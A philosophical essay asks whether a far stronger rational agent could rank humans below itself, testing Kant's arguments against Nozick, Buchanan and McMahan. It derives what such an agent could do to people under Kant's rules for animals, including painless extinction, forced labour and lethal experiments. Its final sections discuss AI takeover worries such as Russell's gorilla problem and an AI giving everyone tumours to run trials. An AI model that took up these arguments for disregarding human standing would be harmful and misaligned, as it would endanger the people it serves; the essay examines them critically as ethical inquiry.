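A rational agent might still be better than us at the thing that makes us persons. Kant describes a "holy will" that always wants what the moral law requires and so never experiences it as a command (4:414). He also distinguishes the ordinary members of the kingdom of ends from its head, who is subject to no other will (4:433–434) and so seems to have a higher status than we do.

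A stronger agent would gain little by claiming to be the head of Kant's kingdom of ends. Kant says that only a completely independent being, with no needs and unlimited power, could be the head. An agent that needed energy, materials or space would be a member like us, however powerful it was. Kant also says that not even God may use a person merely as a means, so the head may not do so either.

### Nozick's middle status

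Kant's readers may share his confidence only because nobody has ever met a higher being. Robert Nozick raised this possibility in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), while discussing a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people may make an animal suffer if the benefits to others are large enough, but may not sacrifice a human being for anyone else's benefit. Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy might stand to us as we usually suppose we stand to animals. He then distinguished three positions a being could occupy:

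| Position | For whose sake may others sacrifice the being? | Who might occupy it |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Nobody's | Human beings, on Kant's view |
| Middle | Only that of beings higher on the scale | Perhaps human beings |
| Bottom | That of beings at its own level or higher | Animals, on the usual view |

If human beings ranked in the middle of a moral hierarchy and had never met a higher being, their moral lives would look exactly the same as if they ranked at the top. People tend to assume that they do rank at the top. In the middle, they would rightly condemn every sacrifice of one human being for another, and they could easily mistake this for a rule against sacrificing human beings for any being. Nozick concluded that the theory that places human beings at the top and the theory that places them in the middle fit equally well with almost all the moral judgments people have actually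 made.

This is a serious problem for someone whose belief in human inviolability rests on what people ordinarily think about murder and slavery. Kant's argument doesn't rest on those judgments. He argues that rational beings must grant one another the worth each claims for itself (4:429), so a stronger agent that regards itself as an end because it is rational must regard us as ends too. It can avoid this conclusion only by giving some other ground for its own worth.

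Nozick imagined higher beings who say that, once mature, they see that they may sacrifice us to preserve their higher capacities. As children they pass through all the stages of moral development that psychologists find in human beings, and then through fourteen more. They can't explain their reasoning to us because we haven't reached the later stages. Nozick noted that later stages need not be better, since people also have to pass through earlier stages of life to become senile. But he thought it would be hard to remain certain of our own view after meeting such beings.

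Kant gives people a reason not to defer to Nozick's visitors. In the *Groundwork* he says that even the "Holy One of the Gospel" must first be compared with our own ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy (4:408). In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he says that when a voice told Abraham to kill his son, Abraham should have replied that he was certain he ought not to do it, but not certain that the voice was God's (7:63). People could give the visitors the same reply, because an unexplained claim to moral insight can't make it anyone's duty to submit to being sacrificed.

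But the visitors claim only that *they* do no wrong, which doesn't require us to agree that we have such a duty. They might be right even if we could never see why. Kant would have to answer with his view that rational beings share one moral law, so that no further insight could overturn its prohibitions, but the visitors reject that view.

### One threshold or two?

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan asked whether people with abilities greatly improved by biotechnology would have a higher moral status than everyone else. He argued that they would not, at least on theories like Kant's. On these theories, persons have their status because they can respond to reasons and hold one another accountable. Anyone who has enough of this capacity is a person, and having more of it does not give them a higher status.

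Buchanan also found it hard to say what a status above personhood would be. Persons already have claims that others may not set aside for the general good, and it isn't obvious what a better claim would be. One possibility, based on Nozick's table, is that the higher being is allowed to sacrifice the lower but not the reverse. That still leaves open which ability would entitle the higher being to do so.

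Equal status doesn't always bring equal rights, as Buchanan recognised. An eight-year-old is a person but may not sign a contract or drive a car. A stronger agent could accept everything Kant says about equality and still decide that human beings are too foolish to manage their own affairs. It might sincerely be looking after them, and it wouldn't be using them merely as means.

In an essay of 1793, Kant called a government that treats its subjects as a father treats immature children the greatest despotism imaginable (8:290–291). His refusal to give passive citizens a vote weakens this objection. But he also required that the laws let anyone work his way up from passive to active citizenship (6:315). If a stronger agent gave a vote only to those who could follow its reasoning, no human being could work his way up, and Kant could at least object on that ground.

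Jeff McMahan, another American philosopher, was less confident about the threshold. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) he considered beings whose mental capacities exceed ours as far as ours exceed those of animals. Most people think they may treat animals worse than human beings because humans have higher capacities. If that reason is sound, it is hard to see why still higher capacities should make no difference. A defender of the threshold has to explain why the step from a chimpanzee to a human being matters so much more than an equally large step beyond us.

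A Kantian can answer that the step from animals to humans matters because of the ability it brings, not because of its size. On Kant's view, a creature has duties only if it can ask whether its reasons are good ones. A chimpanzee might be much cleverer than a frog without being any closer to having duties. Humans already have this ability, so a far stronger rational being would only be better at using it.

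The case for counting human beings as persons is weaker for those who can't ask whether they are persons. McMahan's article discusses people with severe cognitive disabilities, some of whom have mental capacities no greater than those of certain animals. If standing depends on the capacity to reason, these people seem to lack standing. Korsgaard replies that infants, people with dementia and people with severe cognitive disabilities are still rational beings, because they are at a stage of life when reason is undeveloped or not working, or are unable to reason well. She says that this claim needs a defence, but she doesn't give one in her lecture.

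A stronger agent would have reason to ask for that defence. It might agree that the woman with the debt is a person but see no sign of reason in a newborn baby. Kantians would then have to persuade it that belonging to a reasoning species, or having a future capacity to reason, is enough to make the baby a person. A threshold protects everyone above it equally, but it also makes being above it very important.

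### Could a stronger agent draw the line above us?

Now suppose that a stronger agent doesn't dispute that we can reason. It says that reasoning was never the important thing. It has a further capacity, which we can call "insight", and it argues about us as Kant argued about animals:

1. To owe a duty to someone is to be constrained by that being's will.
2. Only a will with insight can constrain another will that has insight.
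3. Human beings have no insight.
4. So beings with insight have no duties to human beings.

A Kantian should object to the second step. The stronger agent can still consider a principle, ask whether everyone could act on it, and hold itself to the answer, as we can. If that ability was enough to place it under obligations to other rational beings before it gained insight, it is hard to see how insight could release it from them. Insight might give it further duties to others of its kind. A woman who has a child gains new duties to the child, but she still has to pay her neighbour what she owes him.

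The stronger agent could answer that human beings treated animals the same way. Like animals, we can feel pain and want things, but Kant drew the line at our additional capacity to reason. If he could set aside the capacity to suffer that we share with animals, the stronger agent may also disregard the capacity to reason that it shares with us.

Kant would reply that the two cases differ because suffering never created duties. A wolf has no duty to a sheep, so when human beings became rational, they did not cancel any existing obligations between creatures that feel. Creatures that reason do have obligations to one another, and a stronger rational being is already subject to them. This is the best reply available to a traditional Kantian, and it explains why he can protect human beings from higher beings without having to protect animals from human beings.

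However, the fact that a wolf has no duties doesn't show that human beings have none to the sheep. Wolves can't have duties to anyone, so we can't infer from their case what a creature that *can* have duties owes to one that can only suffer. Kant needs the further premise that only a lawgiver can be owed a duty. The stronger agent's second step has the same form, with "insight" in place of lawgiving. Under both premises, a being must share the highest capacity around before others can owe it anything.

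A Kantian could fairly demand an explanation from the stronger agent, since Kant explained how lawgiving creates obligations and the agent has only named its insight. Between equals, this objection would be decisive until the agent explained itself. But we never explained lawgiving to the sheep, and Kant didn't think our right to use animals depended on doing so. If the agent's explanation is beyond us for the same reason that Kant's is beyond a sheep, our failure to understand it doesn't show that it is false.

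Korsgaard can give another reply because she bases a being's claim to consideration on its having a good of its own. Human beings would keep that claim wherever the stronger agent drew the line for personhood. Even if that agent had a real insight that humans lack, a person's pain would still be bad, just as a dog's pain is bad although the dog lacks reason. A traditional Kantian can't use this reply for human beings without also applying it to animals.

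A human being facing a far stronger rational being can still rely on the difference between the man and the sheep in Kant's story. The sheep can't dispute the claim that nature made its pelt for someone else. If a stronger agent made the same claim about a human being, he could ask what entitled it to say so. An agent that answered him with reasons, and was prepared to change its mind if they were bad, would already be treating him as a person. An agent that heard the question but took what it wanted anyway would be doing what Kant says no higher being has a right to do, though Kant's argument alone couldn't stop it.

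## What could a stronger agent do to human beings under Kant's rules for animals?

Suppose a stronger agent listens to a human being's objections and isn't moved by them. It has moral laws and keeps its duties to itself and its equals. But it regards human beings as things, the way Kant regarded animals, and it strictly follows his rules for animals in how it treats us.

Kant would say that this agent has already gone wrong, because he thinks every rational being must count human beings as persons. What follows is therefore a derivation from his rules, and not his view of what anyone may do to us. It starts from three assumptions:

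1. The agent has duties only to itself and its equals.
2. It feels sympathy with human beings when it sees them suffer.
3. This sympathy helps it do its duty to its equals.

By the argument of §17, the stronger agent may do what it likes with people, within two limits. It has a duty to itself not to dull its sympathy by treating them cruelly, and it owes some gratitude for long service.

### Killing

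The agent may kill a human being for almost any reason, as long as it does so quickly and without torment. If it wants to build something where a village stands, it may kill the villagers in their sleep, even if moving them would be only slightly more trouble.

People are harder to kill without torment than pigs are. Bentham excused eating animals partly because they lack our long anticipation of what is coming. If a woman learns on Monday that the agent will kill her painlessly on Friday, she will spend the week in dread, so the agent has to hide its plan from her. Her children will grieve for her and wonder whether they are next. Killing some people and sparing others therefore causes great suffering among those spared, which a sympathetic agent has reason to avoid.

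This reason disappears if the agent kills everyone in a second, without warning, because nobody would dread it, feel it or mourn afterwards. Kant sets no limit on how many animals people may kill, so under the same rules the agent would have no limit on how many people it may kill. Judged only by the suffering it causes, killing all of humanity would be easier to justify than killing half, which would leave survivors to grieve.

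Other parts of Kant's view do little to prevent this. His remark about hardened butchers might give the agent a reason not to kill people one after another for years, but an agent that ended humanity in a second would kill only once. Kant also condemns the wanton destruction of beautiful things, so the agent may not wipe us out just to destroy something. That rule protects us no better than it protects crystals, and it doesn't apply if the agent wants the planet for some purpose.

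An agent that painlessly killed all human beings would lose the chance to share in their joys, whereas a farmer who slaughters his piglets can still enjoy watching the next litter. A Kantian might object on this ground, but the difference is small because the agent's duty is to preserve its capacity for sympathy, which it can still exercise on its equals or on whales. Kant's rules on killing therefore do not exclude a painless end to humanity.

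### Labour

The agent may make people work up to the limit of their strength without their consent, and they are not allowed to quit. It decides how much each person can bear, as a miller does for his horse.

Kant adds that human beings have to put up with such work too, probably to defend the permission rather than to limit it. But suppose the agent treats the remark as a limit and demands no harder work from people than it does itself. If it compares amounts of work, the limit doesn't protect us, because no human task would exceed what a much stronger agent does. If it compares effort, the limit protects us better as long as the agent's own work is easy for it, but an agent that exhausts itself every day could exhaust us too.

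The agent may not work people to death, as masters did on the sugar islands. But it may keep them for life, move them wherever it likes and pay them nothing. A sugar planter who gave his slaves enough food and rest to stay healthy would have met the condition Kant sets on working a horse.

The general ban on cruelty protects people more than it protects horses, because people suffer from more things. A man with light work may still despair because he can never leave it, or because the agent has sent his daughter to another continent. An agent that sees his despair has as much reason to relieve it as to relieve his hunger.

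It could also end the workers' despair by breeding them to be docile, as people have done with sheep and dogs. Nothing in §17 forbids this. After enough generations, the human workers might like hauling stones and never think of leaving, so the agent would have no suffering to sympathise with.

### Experiments

The agent may perform agonizing experiments on people for a practical purpose if nothing else would achieve it. Suppose it has to give ten people a fatal disease to find a cure for a disease among its equals. Kant's clause doesn't forbid this, just as it doesn't forbid Banting and Best's work on dogs. It wouldn't forbid the experiment even if ten million people had to die to cure something no worse than hay fever, because, as Camenzind points out, Kant doesn't require the agent to weigh harm against benefit.

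The requirement that a painful experiment be done only when there is no other way should protect us better the more intelligent the agent is. An agent that could calculate what a drug does in the body might not need to test it on anyone. Most painful experiments would then be avoidable, and performing them would be cruel.

But people would have the least protection from an agent that was curious about human beings themselves, because no other creature could stand in for them in its experiments. Suppose the agent wants to know what grief does to a mother, merely out of curiosity, and can find out only by killing her child and watching her. On the better reading of Kant's clause, he doesn't condemn this experiment, because the agent has no other way of finding out.

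Kant also leaves it to the experimenter to judge whether an experiment is practical, so nobody could check the agent's reasons. If we couldn't understand the agent's purposes, it could call any experiment practical, and no human being could show that it was wrong.

### Gratitude

If the agent follows Kant's remark about old horses and dogs, it should be grateful to a man who has worked in its mines for forty years, and show its gratitude by giving him some care in his old age. A very powerful agent could easily feed one old man, so it couldn't say it was too poor, as the widow with the old horse can. In this respect Kant's rules require more of a stronger agent than of most people who own horses.

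Kant's rules for animals require nothing for a girl who loses a hand in her first month at the mine, since she has done the agent hardly any service. A far stronger agent might have no work for human beings. It would then owe us no gratitude, and we would all be in the position of the pig, which Kant lets people kill without any thought of gratitude.

The agent might still owe something for past favours, for instance if human beings had made or taught it. Kant says that gratitude between persons extends even to ancestors whose names nobody knows (6:455). But with animals he mentions gratitude only for the animal's own long service, so the great-grandchildren of the agent's makers would have a weak claim to its gratitude.

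### An agent without sympathy, equals or sight of the harm

So far the agent has resembled a decent farmer in that it feels sympathy, has equals, and sees what it does to people. The table shows what happens to Kant's reason against cruelty if one of these is missing. The result partly depends on whether the agent owes the duty to itself, as in Kant's book, or to its equals, as the lecture notes suggest.

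| What the agent lacks | If it owes the duty to itself | If it owes the duty to its equals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It has a reason not to be cruel | It has a reason not to be cruel |
| Sympathy | No reason | No reason |
| Equals | It has a reason not to be cruel | No reason |
| Sight of the harm | No reason | No reason |

Cruelty can't dull the sympathy of an agent that has never felt any. Such an agent may still treat its equals well, because Kant thinks people can do their duty without help from their feelings. In the *Groundwork*, he describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to others' suffering but helps them because he ought to. Kant finds the highest moral worth in such a character (4:398–399). An agent like this could keep every promise to its equals and torture human beings for amusement, and the argument from sympathy would give it no reason to stop.

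The argument also weakens as the agent becomes morally better. Müller says that acting on sympathy is a means to other people's happiness "for beings like us", but an agent with a holy will does not need this means. Because it would always do its duty to its equals anyway, it would have less reason to protect its sympathy by sparing us.

A Kantian could argue that an agent without sympathy ought to acquire some. But Kant tells people to cultivate the sympathetic feelings they already have by nature (6:457), and he says nobody can have a duty to acquire certain other feelings, such as love of one's neighbour (6:399). Baranzke's reading offers a better reply, because it treats cruelty as a moral failure whatever it does to the agent's feelings. She would then have to explain why tormenting a thing is wrong if the reason lies neither in the thing nor in those feelings.

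A stronger agent might also be able to repair its feelings. Suppose it torments people all day and restores its sympathy to full strength every evening. Kant says cruelty gradually wears sympathy away, but that doesn't happen here. A Kantian can compare this agent to a drunkard. Kant counts drunkenness and gluttony as violations of a duty to oneself, partly because they leave a person unable to use his powers properly for a time (6:427), even if he recovers by the next morning. The comparison succeeds if it is wrong to be without sympathy even during hours when one doesn't need it.

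Müller thinks it is, since he agrees with Patrick Kain that people must keep themselves in good moral condition whether or not they will ever need sympathy. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has sympathy but no equals. Like the castaway with his goat, it would still have a duty to itself not to be cruel to us, even though it believed it had no duties to anyone else.

This reply is convincing if the agent merely happens to be alone, since the castaway's sympathy would help him if a ship arrived. The reply is less convincing if the agent could never have an equal, because it is unclear what use sympathy would then have.

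It might even be unclear whether an agent has equals. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and suggests that there may be no definite number of persons it should count as. If each copy had duties to the others, each would have a use for sympathy while they were apart.

Kain and Müller's reply doesn't help with an agent that never had any sympathy, since it has none to preserve. It also doesn't help with harm the agent never sees. Suppose the agent diverts a river for some project, and the people in a city downstream die of thirst. If the agent never looks at the city, its sympathy is not weakened, just as a shopper's sympathy is not weakened if he never sees the pig.

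The agent might well *know* what would happen to the city. Whether knowing is enough depends on how its feelings work. One crying child usually upsets people more than a report of a million deaths, but a stronger agent might respond to the report as strongly as we do to the child. Kant's ban on cruelty would then cover much more of what the agent did. The ban would also give the agent a motive to stop reading such reports, because constant exposure to suffering can exhaust sympathy.

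### Gorillas and sheep

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that it could treat people much as people treat animals. According to the NZ Herald, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas have essentially no future except the one human beings allow them, and we might end up in the same position. The NZ Herald also reports his example of an AI that has to cure cancer and gives all of us tumours so that it can run trials, because this is the quickest way. Kant could condemn that despite its practical purpose, since there may be other ways to find a cure. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI treats weaker agents. They hope that an AI that passed it would avoid "domesticating" human beings. But their formal criterion requires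 a high degree of control over the weaker agents, a high degree of use for the AI's own goals, and only a limited degree of care, so an AI that kept people as a good farmer keeps sheep could pass.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that a superintelligent AI might treat us well in the hope that a still more advanced one would treat it well in turn, though he admits he has no empirical evidence for this. In Kant's terms, this motive would be prudence, and it wouldn't protect us from an AI that could prevent any successor from arising. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, proposes that companies build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it wants to care for people and protect them (Fortune, 2026). This would supply the sympathy that Kant's argument needs and that AI may lack. It might also work better than Kant's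 argument, since a mother doesn't feed her child to preserve her own moral character. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) adds that human beings still have a chance to shape how such machines behave, which gorillas can't effectively do with us.

### What people can say for themselves

Kant's limits on labour and torment would be easier to apply to people than to animals, at least for an agent that wanted to apply them. Gorillas and horses can resist but can't argue, whereas a person can tell the agent where it hurts and whether the work is wearing him out. The agent would still decide how hard he must work, but it would be less likely to mistake his panic for joy, as the owner in Müller's example does with the cat.

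Kant's limits on how we treat animals don't require the agent to listen to people. It could keep them where it never hears them, much as the meat industry keeps pigs out of its customers' sight. Refusing to work would give people bargaining power only if the agent needed them, and a horse that won't move has a little of the same power.

A person can also say that the agent *wrongs* him. In the *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant denies any duty to an old dog because it cannot judge. That reason doesn't apply to the miner whom the agent wants to kill after forty years of service. He can judge, and he can say that the agent has profited from his work and would condemn one of its equals for treating another this way.

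The agent could answer that the miner only seems to judge. In the same lecture Kant called animals an "analogue of humanity" (27:459, quoted by Camenzind), since they resemble us in many ways but, in his view, lack reason. The agent might likewise regard human argument as an analogue of real argument, and give it no more weight than we give a parrot's "good morning".

But people, unlike parrots, sometimes answer objections, withdraw a demand when somebody shows that it is unfair, and admit that a rule they rely on also counts against them. If the agent had watched them do this, it would need much stronger evidence to deny that they can judge than Kant needed to deny that a dog can.
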